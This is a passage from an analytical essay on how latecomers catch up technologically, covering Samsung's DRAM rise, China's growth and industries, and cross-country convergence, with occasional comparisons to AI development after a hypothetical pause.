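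The finding about damage can be reconciled with Jánossy's theory, which implies that countries grow faster after a larger loss. A larger loss can make recovery less likely and still lead to faster growth in the countries that do recover. The Western European studies could find only the faster growth, because they covered countries that were recovering well. Similarly, a longer pause in a technology would make the field less likely to stay intact, but would lead to a bigger burst of progress if it did.

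Lasting peace seems to matter most. In about 40 percent of the cases in the IMF chapter, fighting resumed within five years, and in those countries output did not recover at all. Fighting does direct damage, and the fear of more fighting discourages investment. AI companies might also invest less if they thought governments would soon impose another pause, which would make the burst at the end of the first one smaller.

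The other big difference is whether skilled people stay. East German industry had slightly more capacity in 1948 than in 1936, even though the Soviet Union had dismantled many plants, so it was not badly short of equipment either. But the border cut its specialised factories off from their suppliers and customers in the west, and skilled workers and thousands of small and medium-sized firms left. According to the VoxEU column, division did irreparable damage in the east, while the west recovered.

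Much of Eastern Europe lost even more people. The populations of Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union shrank by 10 to 20 percent between 1939 and 1950. War, the Holocaust and the expulsion of ethnic Germans left many factories and shops without the people who knew how to run them. The column argues that this loss of skilled people explains more of Eastern Europe's later weakness than communism does. The two effects are hard to separate because the countries that lost the most people also got central planning. Still, the argument fits well with Jánossy's theory that the old trend survives only as long as the skills do.

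## South Korea's memory-chip makers

West Germany's growth is hard to interpret because a country's output depends on so many things. Progress in memory chips is much easier to measure. The main kind, dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), holds the data a computer is working on. Each new generation stores four times as many bits per chip as the last: 64 kilobits (64K), 256K, 1 megabit (1M), 4M and so on. According to the Computer History Museum, the leading firms brought out a new generation about every three years.

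In the early 1980s those firms were American and Japanese. South Korea had assembled chips for foreign companies since the 1960s, but it made very few of its own. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) quotes a confidential report in which a Korean public research institute advised the government against trying to build a chip industry. The institute said such an industry needed a population of over 100 million, an income per head above $10,000 and a home market for more than half of its output. Korea met none of these conditions. Samsung, one of the country's big family-controlled conglomerates, went ahead anyway in 1983, and by 1992 it was the largest DRAM producer in the world.

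### The lag in each generation

| Generation | First producer | Samsung | Samsung's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1979 (American and Japanese firms) | November 1983 | About 4 years |
| 256K | About the end of 1982 (Japan) | End of 1984 | About 2 years |
| 1M | About mid-1985 (Japan) | July 1986 | About 1 year |
| 4M | About mid-1987 (Japan) | February 1988 | About 6 months |
| 16M | 1989 (Toshiba) | 1990 | Up to a year, but first to mass-produce |
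| 64M | 1992 (Samsung) | 1992 | None |

Most of Samsung's dates come from S. Ran Kim's *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry* (1996). The 1M date and the lags for 256K and 1M come from a blog post, *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009), which cites no sources. The leaders' dates for the 256K, 1M and 4M chips are Samsung's dates minus the reported lags, so they are rough.

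Samsung's progress looks slower in other accounts. Kenney (1998), in *Institutions and knowledge*, puts Korea two years behind Japan on the 1M chip and one year behind on the 4M. ETRI, the state laboratory that coordinated a joint 4M project, also reports a one-year lag and says the project was completed in February 1989. The difference is partly because Samsung had a working 4M chip a year before the joint project finished. The 64M date is also uncertain, since ETRI (2015) describes a world first in 1992 but its other history gives 1993. In all of these accounts, though, the gap shrank with each generation and then closed.

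By the dates in the table, Samsung closed a four-year gap in about nine years, advancing about 1.4 times as fast as the frontier on average. It was fastest at the start, going from 64K to 256K in about a year, while the leaders had taken about three. The lag then halved with each generation up to 4M, about every 17 months. By comparison, Cichy's estimates implied a halving time of about twenty years for whole countries.

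### How Samsung caught up

Samsung licensed its first designs, for the 64K and 256K chips, from Micron, then a small American firm. Kenney explains that many American companies were leaving the DRAM business because of Japanese competition and were willing to sell what they knew. Nobody would sell a design for the 1M chip, so from then on Korean engineers had to produce their own. The fastest part of Samsung's catch-up, from 64K to 256K, therefore relied on Micron's designs.

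Samsung also bought its machines abroad, and much of the know-how came from the suppliers. Their engineers installed the equipment in Korea and taught the buyers to use it, much as a Platt Brothers engineer had done for the Osaka cotton mill. China's chip makers can no longer count on this kind of help.

Kenney thinks the most important source of knowledge was the offices and laboratories that Korean firms opened in Silicon Valley. The firms recruited experienced engineers there, some for the American laboratories and some for Korea. Samsung's American subsidiary developed chips and passed them to the parent company for mass production. The management scholar Linsu Kim, whose work Kenney draws on, argued that Korea succeeded mainly because its firms accumulated knowledge, and that they had to collect tacit know-how as well as written knowledge.

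Hyundai's experience supports Linsu Kim's argument. Hyundai was also a rich conglomerate with a Silicon Valley laboratory and licensed American designs, but it had no experience in electronics. It was able to buy chip designs in months but took years to learn to manufacture them. Its first chips failed in mass production, and its *yield*, the share of chips that work, stayed below 30 percent on a licensed 256K design. Hyundai recovered by manufacturing 256K chips for Texas Instruments from 1986, which taught it how to run the process. By 1988 it had the best yield of any Korean firm.

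Samsung's next method, developing two generations of chips at once, came from Japan. In the 1970s, Japanese firms were closing the gap on 1K chips when the Americans brought out the 4K chip, and had almost mastered the 4K when the 16K appeared. They then developed the 16K and 64K chips in parallel. Japan had a 64K chip in 1979, at almost the same time as the United States, and soon took the lead. Samsung did the same with the 4M and 16M chips, and later started on the 64M and 256M chips before its factories had produced any 16M ones.

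Samsung also worked in parallel on smaller problems. When a chip failed, other firms usually checked the possible causes one at a time, starting with the most likely, while Samsung's teams checked about five at once. The government's 4M project also ended up with firms working in parallel. Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) were supposed to cooperate, but they distrusted each other and each did the research in its own laboratories. Some knowledge still spread, because each firm had to present its progress to a committee that included its rivals.

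AI developers could use parallel development after a universal pause because, unlike licences, foreign machines and experienced recruits, it does not depend on somebody else being ahead. Developers would need enough money and staff to work on two generations at once, and they would be guessing about the second one.

The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to $0.30 a year later, just after Samsung entered the market. By the end of 1986 Samsung had lost about $250 million on chips. It kept building factories because its other businesses could pay for them. Between 1987 and 1992, Samsung's chip division invested about 40 percent of its revenue, twice the industry average.

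### Skipping stages

In *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging* (2001), the economists Keun Lee and Chaisung Lim study several Korean industries to find out when catching up works. They distinguish three patterns. A *path-following* latecomer goes through the same stages as the leader, but faster. A *stage-skipping* latecomer follows the same path but skips some stages. A *path-creating* latecomer leaves the leader's path and develops something different.

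They count memory chips as a case of stage-skipping, because Korean firms started with 64K chips and never made the 1K, 4K or 16K generations. Shin objects that any late entrant skips obsolete products, and that this doesn't explain how Samsung took the lead. Samsung made every generation from 64K on, and took first place largely by mass-producing the 4M chip, which it had developed alongside the 16M. Shin prefers the term "stage-compressing".

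Shin is right about how the lead changed hands, and Lee and Lim are right about how Samsung entered the industry. Skipping three generations used up a backlog and saved Samsung many years of work, but the company still started four years behind. It closed the rest of the gap by compressing the later stages, which did not use up a backlog.

Television is a better test of path creation. Korean firms became very large producers of conventional sets but stayed at the cheap end of the market. Kenney reports that Samsung made its first flat tube for wide-screen sets five years after Japanese firms introduced them, using technology licensed from Japan. Lee, Lim and Song (2005), in *Emerging Digital Technology as a Window of Opportunity and Technological Leapfrogging*, argue that the switch to digital television then gave Korean firms a chance to leap ahead. The contrast between conventional and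 digital sets is good evidence that a change of technology can help a stalled follower, but weaker evidence that a follower can choose when to leap ahead, because Korean firms had to wait for digital television.

### Windows of opportunity

Carlota Perez and Luc Soete had made a more general version of this argument in 1988. They thought latecomers get their best chance when a new kind of technology replaces an old one across much of the economy. The leaders' factories and experience lose value, and nobody has much practice with the new methods, so a newcomer with educated people can start almost level with the leaders. Perez and Soete called such periods *windows of opportunity*. Shin writes that Keun Lee and Franco Malerba later extended the idea to single industries, where a window can also open because of new demand or a change in government policy.

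Two technical choices in the late 1980s seem to have given Samsung opportunities to catch up. One was the size of the wafer, the silicon disc on which firms make many chips at once. Equipment for 8-inch wafers cost 1.4 times as much as equipment for 6-inch ones but produced 1.8 times as much. Samsung bought early, during a recession, and large discounts reduced its price to 1.2 times that of 6-inch equipment. The other choice was how to fit more memory cells onto a chip. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest DRAM makers, dug the cells into the silicon, while Samsung and Hitachi stacked them on top. Digging produced poor yields, and Toshiba and NEC had to switch partway through development.

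However, everyone in the industry faced the same choices, and the leading firms split about evenly, with sensible reasons on both sides. If Samsung had bet on digging, historians might now describe the choice as a trap for latecomers. The next change of wafer size is a fairer test, because by then Samsung was the leader. Under the theory, a challenger should have moved first, but Samsung began running a 12-inch pilot line in 1997, two to four years before its competitors, and widened its lead.

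The strongest case for a window of opportunity rests on a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan, meant to stop Japanese firms from selling chips too cheaply. It effectively set a minimum price for DRAMs, and Japanese firms cut production. The price of 256K chips stopped falling and rose slightly over the next three years. Samsung, which had been close to running out of money, earned back five years of investment in about one year. Japanese firms also made an extra $3–4 billion, so the agreement didn't weaken them directly, but it kept a new competitor in business.

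The agreement restricted prices and sales, not research, so it was not a pause. It is still a useful warning about restrictions that bind only the leaders. Samsung needed only a few years in which Japanese firms could not undercut it, even if they kept developing chips.

### Is it easier to enter a fast-moving field?

In a 2013 book, Keun Lee argued that latecomers should choose technologies with short cycles, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. Lee measures cycle length by the age of the patents that new patents cite. A newcomer to a short-cycle field has less old knowledge to learn, and the leaders' experience is less useful.

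Shin's comparison with steel suggests that starting fresh helps a latecomer less in memory chips, even though a new contest began every three years and a firm could sell a 4M chip without knowing how to make a 4K one. Steelmakers replaced their technology rarely, so when better furnaces arrived the leaders were stuck with old ones, and Germany and later Japan overtook them. Chip makers replace their equipment in every generation whether they are ahead or behind, so a latecomer gains less of an advantage from new equipment and has to keep spending to replace it.

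Microprocessors are an even bigger problem for Lee's claim. They also improve fast, but Intel led that market from 1971 until at least 2015, when Shin was writing. Once Samsung took the lead in memory, it kept it for decades, although the cycle was as short as before.

A predictable path may matter more than a short cycle. Kenney points out that everyone knew a 256K chip would follow the 64K, and a 1M chip would follow that. A follower could therefore start work on the next product before the leader had finished it. DRAMs were also interchangeable, so customers would buy from an unknown firm if its chips were good and cheap. This was less true by the late 1990s, when the number of technical standards for a DRAM had risen from about 10 to over 300, and the leaders helped to write them.

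### What stayed slow

Even Samsung found it hard to raise yields more quickly. After developing the 16M chip, the earlier leaders took three years to get it into mass production, and Samsung took two. Samsung was 1.5 times as fast at this step, compared with three times as fast when it was going from one bought design to the next. S. Ran Kim explains that each firm learns from long experiments with its own production line, and that this knowledge is hard to transfer. In 2001, after almost twenty years of making DRAMs, Samsung got close to an 80 percent yield in the first full run of a new factory, which the industry had thought impossible.

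Korea caught up in using chip-making machines but made much less progress in building them. It imported 97 percent of its machines in 1989 and still imported 91 percent in 1994, when Samsung was already the market leader. Japan had cut its imported share to about half by 1980. Relying on imports may even have helped Korean chip makers at first, because they could choose the best machine from any country, while Japanese firms tended to buy from their usual suppliers.

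Korea had reached the frontier in memory chips, but its skills did not carry over easily even to a closely related product, logic chips, which process data instead of storing it. In 1993, memory made up 85 percent of Korean chip production but only 28 percent of world demand. Microprocessors and other logic chips made up 40 percent of world demand but about 5 percent of Korean production. Logic chips depend more on original design and less on manufacturing than memory chips do, so Samsung's methods were less useful for making them.

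Samsung's arrival at the frontier did not make memory chips advance any faster. The Computer History Museum dates the arrival of the first gigabit DRAM to 2000, seven generations and 21 years after the 64K chip of 1979. That is three years per generation, the same pace as before. Samsung showed a 256M chip in 1994 and a 1-gigabit chip in 1996, which suggests a two-year pace, but both were early versions.

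### Keeping the lead

Samsung stayed ahead for a long time by continuing to do what had worked when it was behind. It invested early, often during recessions, and used the methods it was developing for future chips to shrink the ones it was already selling. Its 1995 version of the 16M chip was less than half the size of its 1991 version, so each wafer held many more chips.

Samsung's lead was never completely safe. In 2021 Micron, which had sold Samsung its first design, became the first to mass-produce a new generation of DRAM, according to Daum News' *Samsung Elec, SK hynix's memory supremacy challenged by Micron tech advance*. A more serious challenge came from high-bandwidth memory, a stack of DRAM chips placed next to an AI processor to feed it data quickly. After 2023 Samsung's Korean rival SK Hynix became the main supplier of this memory for Nvidia's AI processors, and in early 2025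 it overtook Samsung in total DRAM sales.

SK Hynix grew out of Hyundai's and LG's chip businesses and was in deep financial trouble in the early 2000s. Shin reports that an engineer who left Samsung in 2001 brought Samsung's production methods with him, and that this was crucial to SK Hynix's recovery. Samsung had also caught up by hiring people who knew how to make chips. High-bandwidth memory gave firms a new chance to overtake the leader, as Perez and Soete would expect of a new technology, but SK Hynix had already spent two decades at or near the frontier when it passed Samsung.

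## China after 1978 and the countries that stalled

China started much further behind than Samsung, which caught up in one product, and has tried to catch up in almost everything at once. In 1978, China's income per head was one fortieth of the American level and one tenth of Brazil's (Zhu 2012, *Understanding China's Growth*).

Isolation and political upheaval had widened the gap. The United States banned trade with China from 1950 to 1971, and in 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew the engineers who had been helping to build Chinese factories. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialise through mass campaigns, caused a famine that killed tens of millions. During the Cultural Revolution, universities held no entrance examinations for over a decade.

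Deng Xiaoping came to power in 1978 and began to lift the restrictions. Farm families could sell whatever they grew above a quota. Foreign companies could open factories in special coastal zones from 1980, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

### From one fortieth to one third

Official figures for the growth of China's GDP, in percent a year, show three very fast decades and then a long slowdown:

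| 1981–90 | 1991–2000 | 2001–10 | 2011–20 | 2021–25 | 2026 (first nine months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

China's growth sped up after 1978 without the decades of preparation that Japan had needed, though the economy was already growing at a decent rate. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, put its growth in income per head at 4.3 percent a year from 1968 to 1977, 7.6 percent from 1977 to 1991 and 8.6 percent from 1991 to 2010. Removing bad policies had a quick effect because China already had steelworks, engineers and widespread primary schooling.

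China grew as fast in its third decade of reform as in its first, and slowed only after that. This fits the logistic model better than Nelson and Phelps's linear model, which predicts the fastest growth at the start.

Keun Lee, the economist who studied how Korean firms caught up, reports in *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling* (2026) that China's income per head, adjusted for differences in prices, rose from 29.2 percent of the American level in 2021 to 33.5 percent in 2026. China's total GDP at market exchange rates fell from 76.6 percent of American GDP in 2021 to 63.8 percent in 2025. Lee blames the early part of the fall on China's strict Covid policy and its property slump. Price-adjusted income per head is the better measure of catch-up because exchange rates can move a lot without any change in what factories can do.

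If the frontier advances by 2 percent a year, China was about 186 years behind it in 1978 and is about 55 years behind now. Over those 48 years, China advanced 3.7 times as fast as the frontier on average, and nearly five times as fast in the 2000s. No large country had done this before, though China has still reached only a third of the American level.

China's current growth is also unusual because the economy once grew through rising investment and is now growing while investment falls. GDP grew by 4.5 percent year on year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). In the first nine months of the year, investment in fixed assets fell by 7.2 percent while exports rose by 16.4 percent, according to the official release on the news portal 中国网 (2026).

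### Investment, farms and borrowed technology

Only part of this growth came from better technology. *Growth and structural transformation in China* (Brandt, Hsieh and Zhu, 2008) reports that between 1978 and 2004 output per worker grew by 6.75 percent a year in farming and 4.65 percent outside farming, but by 6.96 percent in the economy as a whole.

Output per worker could grow faster in the whole economy than in either sector because workers moved between them. The average factory worker produced several times as much as the average farm worker, so moving from a farm to a factory raised national output per worker even if neither the farm nor the factory improved. Agriculture made up about 28 percent of output in 1978. If nobody had changed sector, the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by their 1978 shares of output, would have given overall growth of about 5.4 percent a year. The move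 off the farms therefore added roughly 1.6 percentage points a year, almost a quarter of total growth. This is a rough estimate, because farms with too many workers also become more productive per worker when some of them leave.

Investment was the other big contributor to growth. Brandt and Zhu (2010) report that in most economy-wide studies, productivity and extra inputs contribute nearly equally. They also describe an influential dissent by Alwyn Young, who found only modest growth in total factor productivity outside farming between 1978 and 1998.

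Higher estimates put total factor productivity growth at just under 4 percent a year. Subtracting the effect of workers changing sector leaves very roughly 2 percent. That remainder includes foreign technology, but also farmers working harder once they could keep the proceeds and inefficient state firms closing. But some foreign technology arrived inside imported machines, which economists count as investment. So nobody can say exactly how much of China's growth came from adopting what others knew, but it was clearly much less than 9 or 10 percent a year.

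China's headline growth rate after 1978 is a poor guide to how fast an AI developer could advance after a pause, because part of that growth came from moving farm workers into factories, which the developer could not do. The pace of catch-up in individual technologies is a better guide.

### Fast trains and slow engines

China caught up quickly in some industries and barely at all in others:

| | First abroad | China's start | Result |
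|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed trains | 1964 (Japan) | 2004, with bought designs | 350 km/h service in 2008, own designs in 2017 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991 (Sony) | About 2000 | Home of the largest maker of car batteries since 2017 |
| Electric cars | 2008–10 (Tesla, Nissan) | About 2010 | BYD outsold Tesla in 2025 |
| Modern airliner engines | 1950s | About 2010 | Own engine still in tests in 2025 |
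| Extreme ultraviolet chip-making machines | Prototype in 2001, commercial chips in 2019 (ASML) | Prototype in 2025 | No working chips by the end of 2025 |

In 2004 China's railway ministry invited foreign companies to bid to supply high-speed trains, on condition that they taught a Chinese partner how to build them. The ministry let only two Chinese factories negotiate, so the foreign companies had to compete for the world's largest railway market. A Japanese group led by Kawasaki sold 60 trains. Three arrived complete, six came as kits, and Chinese workers built the other 51 with Japanese help.

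In 2008 China opened a line that ran at 350 km/h, faster than any regular rail service in Europe or Japan. After a collision killed 40 people in 2011, the government lowered train speeds, and 350 km/h service did not return until 2017, with trains of Chinese design. By the end of 2025 the high-speed network covered about 50,000 kilometres, more than the rest of the world's combined. Counting from 2004 to 2017, China closed a 40-year gap in 13 years, about four times the normal pace. This estimate is generous, because Chinese engineers had already tested their own train at over 300 km/h in 2002.

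Chinese companies began making lithium-ion cells about nine years after Sony, and in 2017 a Chinese company, CATL, became the world's largest maker of batteries for electric cars. That is about one and a half times the normal speed, which is slower than the industry's reputation suggests. ATL, an early company from which CATL later split off, licensed a Bell Labs patent and found that the batteries swelled after repeated charging. Its engineers fixed this by changing the electrolyte. BYD, another early maker, replaced expensive Japanese machines with large numbers of low-paid workers, much as Japanese cotton mills had done. Growth has not slowed since, and Xinhua reports that Chinese output of lithium-ion batteries rose by 39.5 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

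Good batteries then let Chinese carmakers compete without first catching up in petrol engines. They had built petrol cars in joint ventures with foreign companies since the 1980s but had stayed behind. Every carmaker was fairly new to electric cars, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Like Korean firms in digital television, Chinese carmakers had stalled as followers and got ahead when the technology changed.

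China has had much less success with jet engines. It has built them since 1956, when it began copying a Soviet design, and it spent decades developing a fighter engine good enough to replace the ones it bought from Russia. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM International, a French-American company. Chinese engineers began developing a replacement, the CJ-1000A, around 2010 and were still testing it in 2025. That year the United States suspended sales of engine technology for the C919 for about a month, which showed how much the programme still depended on foreign suppliers.

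The gap is also large in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, and the Dutch government has never let it deliver one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, so by that measure China was 24 years behind. Chinese firms have made fairly advanced chips with older ASML machines, but only in small numbers, which limits the country's supply of AI processors.

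Access to suppliers explains a good part of this pattern. Several companies could sell China a fast train, and each feared losing the order to a competitor. Battery makers could buy materials and equipment from Japan and South Korea. The few companies that make large jet engines will sell the engines but not the knowledge of how to make them. China cannot buy ASML's best machine.

Written designs helped where trained engineers could use them. Kawasaki handed over drawings and procedures, and much of battery chemistry was in patents and journals. Engineers can learn less from examining a jet engine. Its hottest turbine blades are single crystals of metal with cooling channels inside, and they work in gas hotter than their own melting point. An engineer can cut one open and measure it without learning how to cast a thousand more that don't crack. A small number of firms hold this kind of tacit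 knowledge in jet engines and lithography.

The speed of experiments probably matters as much as any of this. Battery cells are cheap, so a maker can test hundreds of recipes at once and know within months which ones fail. An airliner engine has to run for thousands of hours before regulators let it carry passengers, so each mistake sets the maker back years.

State companies build both the trains and the jet engines, so state ownership does not explain the difference. The size of the initial gap does not explain it either. China was about 40 years behind in high-speed rail and caught up, but it has not caught up in lithography, where it was less far behind when it began a serious effort to build its own machines.

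After a universal pause, AI developers would have no supplier to learn from. But their experiments would be fast, and in that respect they would be more like battery makers than engine makers.

### Lin and Yang

Justin Yifu Lin, chief economist of the World Bank from 2008 to 2012, thinks that China still has much of its latecomer advantage left. In *Advantage of being a latecomer* (2013), he points out that 13 economies used their late start to grow by at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or longer after the Second World War. In his view, borrowing technology is cheaper and safer than inventing it, so a country can keep growing fast as long as a large technology gap remains.

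Yang Xiaokai, a Chinese-Australian economist, argued the opposite in a 2002 lecture in Beijing. Yang thought a latecomer can easily copy machines but struggles to copy institutions, because reform hurts powerful people. In his view, fast growth from copied technology then reduces the pressure to reform, and the problems return later in a worse form. Yang called this the latecomer's disadvantage and wanted constitutional reform to come first. Lin replied that countries could grow without completing such a reform first.

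In late 2012, according to Knowledge at Wharton, Lin said that China could grow by 8 percent a year for the next twenty years with the right reforms. Growth from 2013 to 2026 has averaged about 5.9 percent, and it exceeded 8 percent only in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the first year of the pandemic. To average 8 percent over the full twenty years, China would now have to grow by about 13 percent a year through 2032.

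Lin stressed in 2013 that 8 percent growth was a potential and "not that it is inevitable", as Peking University (2013) reported. Lin, Wen and Gu (2021), in *Prospect of China's Development Potential*, estimated that China could grow about 8 percent a year from 2020 to 2035 but expected 5 to 6 percent. Growth has averaged about 5.2 percent since 2021, within that range, but only because of the rebound in 2021. Since 2022 it has averaged about 4.6 percent. In March 2026 Lin still put the potential at around 8 percent a year through 2035, as Xin (2026) reported in *China has potential to grow at around 8% a year through 2035*.

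A potential that a country never reaches is as hard to disprove as Gerschenkron's undefined "backwardness".

The reasoning behind the 8 percent is also open to question. In The East is Read's *Justin Yifu Lin on how China can grow 6% (2021–35) and 4%*, Lin reasonably rejects forecasts based on how Germany and Japan grew when they had China's present income, because by then they were close to the American level and had less technology left to borrow. Lin instead uses countries that were as far behind the United States as China was in 2019: Germany in 1946, Japan in 1956 and South Korea in 1985. All three then grew by 9 percent a year or more for 16 years. But Germany was restarting idle factories after 1946, unlike China in 2019. Japan and South Korea are better comparisons, but they are two of the most successful latecomers in history.

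Pritchett and Summers based their forecast for China on how well growth in one decade had predicted growth in the next across 142 countries, using no information about China's technology or policies. They forecast growth per head of 5.0 percent a year for 2013–23 and 3.3 percent for the following decade. Actual growth was about 5.7 percent a year in the first decade and has been about 5 percent since. China has therefore grown faster than the average experience of other countries predicted, but more slowly than the potential Lin described. For the first decade, the crude statistical forecast was much closer.

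Yang gave no growth rate or date, so the prediction is harder to test. China has kept catching up in the 24 years since the lecture without the reform Yang called for, which counts against the strong version of the argument. A weaker version still looks plausible. Private investment fell by 10.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026, or 6.7 percent excluding real estate, according to 中国网. Investors who don't trust the government to respect their property would behave like this, but so would investors facing a housing slump and too many factories. The IMF expects growth to fall to 4.0 percent in 2027 and attributes the slowdown to more ordinary causes, including the housing slump, a shrinking workforce and falling returns on investment, according to The Star's *IMF cuts China 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.4%* (2026).

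Lin and Yang both wrote about China as a whole, and neither argument explains why the same country, with the same government and the same gap to exploit, mastered trains in 13 years but has not mastered airliner engines in 70.

### How long fast growth lasts

Germany, Japan, South Korea and China are famous because they caught up. Anyone who studied only these latecomers would greatly overestimate how often a technology gap leads to catch-up.

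Over the long run, most poor countries fell further behind, as Lant Pritchett showed in a 1997 paper, *Divergence, Big Time*. Most poor countries have no income data for 1870, so Pritchett estimated the lowest income on which a population could survive and reasoned that no country could have been poorer than that. The richest country was therefore at most about nine times as rich as the poorest in 1870, compared with about 45 times in 1990.

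Spells of fast growth are fairly common. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, looked for cases in which growth per head rose by at least two percentage points, to at least 3.5 percent a year, and stayed high for eight years. Output also had to pass its earlier peak, which excludes simple recoveries. They found 83 accelerations between 1957 and 1992, in 60 of 106 countries, with growth rising by 4.7 percentage points on average. A typical country had about a one in four chance of starting one in any decade. The count depends heavily on how long fast growth must last, since requiring only five years gives 125 cases and requiring ten gives 37.

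Many of these accelerations did not last. Of the 69 that Hausmann and his co-authors could follow for another ten years, growth stayed above 2 percent in 37, slowed to between 0 and 2 percent in 16, and turned negative in 16. Accelerations were also very hard to predict. Most economic reforms did not produce one, and most accelerations had no obvious connection to reform. China in 1978 is on the list, but removing barriers does not reliably produce the same result in other countries.

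Pritchett and Summers studied the fastest cases, in which income per head grew by more than 6 percent a year. They found 28 such episodes, with a median growth rate of 6.9 percent, more than three times the frontier's normal rate. The median episode lasted nine years, but their method ignored any shorter than eight, so the typical episode may be shorter. Nine years of growth at the median rate would take a country from 20 percent of the frontier's income per head to about 30 percent.

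Of the 21 episodes that had ended by 2010, 19 ended in a slowdown. Median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent, about the world average, so the typical country stopped catching up altogether. Here are some of the longest and some of the more typical episodes:

| | Years | Growth per head | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| South Korea | 1962–91 | 6.3%, then 8.4% | 4.4% |
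| Japan | 1959–70 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Greece | 1960–73 | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Thailand | 1987–95 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Ecuador | 1970–78 | 6.6% | −0.4% |
| Jordan | 1974–82 | 8.2% | −4.4% |

Abramovitz's theory explains why Japan slowed down as it approached the leaders, but not why growth stalled in Ecuador and Jordan while most of the gap remained. Some of the growth episodes were oil booms that had little to do with technology. Even so, a technology gap clearly does not guarantee that a country will keep growing until it catches up.

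Pritchett and Summers think people look too hard for the cause of each slowdown. In their view, very fast growth usually involves some luck, which doesn't last. The correlation between a country's growth in one decade and its growth in the next was only 0.24 to 0.36. Their view is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't help much in determining whether AI developers would slow down for the same reasons as countries like Ecuador.

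### Stuck in the middle

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2024* argues that countries tend to stall in a "middle-income trap" when their income reaches about 10 percent of the American level. Poor countries can grow at first by investing more. Then they have to bring in foreign technology and spread it through the economy, which the report calls infusion, and finally innovate. Each step requires different policies, and the firms that did well under the old ones resist the change. Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti use a model to make a similar argument.

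Only 34 middle-income economies have become high-income since the 1990s, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2024*, and 108 are still middle-income. Over a third of the 34 had help from joining the European Union or finding oil. The 34 are about 24 percent of these 142 economies but have only about 4 percent of the people, with fewer than 250 million compared with 6 billion in the other 108.

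The World Bank's threshold for high income is also low, at $14,375 a year per person, about a sixth of American income. China was just below it in 2025, with $14,230, and Lee concludes that it has probably avoided the trap. *China 2030*, a 2012 report by the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre, gives a stricter count. Only 13 of the 101 economies that were middle-income in 1960 had become high-income by 2008.

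The evidence for a trap at a particular income is weaker than the evidence that stalling is common. Pritchett and Summers estimated a country's yearly chance of a sharp slowdown. For a country with China's 2011 income and average growth, the chance was 4.5 percent. It rose to only 5.7 percent if income was instead $20,000, the most dangerous level, but to 14.4 percent if growth was instead as fast as China's. On these figures, countries stall mainly because they have been growing very fast, and income matters little.

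The World Bank also points out that the median middle-income country has stayed at or below 10 percent of the American level since 1970. This is weaker evidence of stalling than it seems, because successful countries leave the group at the top and poor ones enter at the bottom. The median could therefore stay where it is even if every country in the group were catching up.

Dani Rodrik found that catch-up is much more reliable in formal manufacturing than in the economy as a whole. In his 2013 study of 118 countries, the gap between a country's output per worker in formal manufacturing and the frontier shrank by about 2 to 3 percent a year, whatever the country's policies or institutions. At that rate the gap halves in about 25 to 35 years. Factories may catch up when the rest of the economy does not because they can buy the same machines everywhere and often have to compete with foreign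 producers. But formal factories employ only a small share of workers in most poor countries, so the effect on average income is small.

That share is getting harder to raise. Rodrik (2016) argued that countries are losing manufacturing jobs earlier, and at lower incomes, than European countries did. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, treats this as the weakening of one of the main ways poor countries used to catch up.

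### Has convergence returned?

Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian find in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* that poorer countries have, on average, been catching up with richer ones since about 1995, even without adjusting for their policies. They consider the idea of a middle-income trap out of date, because middle-income countries have grown faster than both poorer and richer countries since the mid-1980s. A Center for Global Development analysis found that 65 percent of the 43 countries that were low-income in 1990 had since grown faster than the rich-country average, as had 82 percent of the 62 middle-income countries.

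Poorer countries did begin to catch up, but very slowly. Kremer, Willis and You (quoted in Center for Global Development 2021) found that they fell behind by 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 and caught up by 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. At the later rate, a gap takes about a century to halve.

Part of the improvement came from rich countries doing worse. Imam estimates that about a third of measured convergence between 1960 and 2019 came from countries near the top falling back. Lee's figures show how far this can go. They give income per head as a percentage of the American level:

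| | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 29.2 (2021) | 33.5 |
| India | 10.4 (2016) | 13.6 |
| Brazil | 30.8 (2011) | About 26 |
| Germany | 97 (2011) | 81 |
| Japan | 86 (about 1990) | 63 |

A latecomer that gets close to the frontier still has to keep up with it. Japan, for example, spent a century catching up and has since lost much of what it gained.

Some researchers deny that poor countries have been catching up at all. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan find that the income gap between rich and poor countries has grown by 170 to 270 percent since 1960, according to AlphaGalileo's *Global North-South income gap has widened dramatically*. Much of the disagreement may be about what to measure. If a poor country's income rises from $1,000 to $4,000 while a rich one's rises from $10,000 to $30,000, the poor country goes from 10 to 13 percent of the rich one's level, but the dollar gap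 almost triples. The percentage better measures technological catch-up, though the dollar gap may matter more to poor people.

The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) reports that developing countries other than China and India are on course for nearly a decade without progress towards rich-country incomes. Almost half of all developing economies have not narrowed the gap since 2019 (Fortune 2026, citing the same report), and about a quarter had a lower income per head at the end of 2025 than in 2019 (World Bank 2026). The pandemic and the energy crisis explain some of this, so it may not last. But the countries that gained no ground had access to more published knowledge than any earlier latecomer.

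## Nuclear weapons programmes after the first bomb

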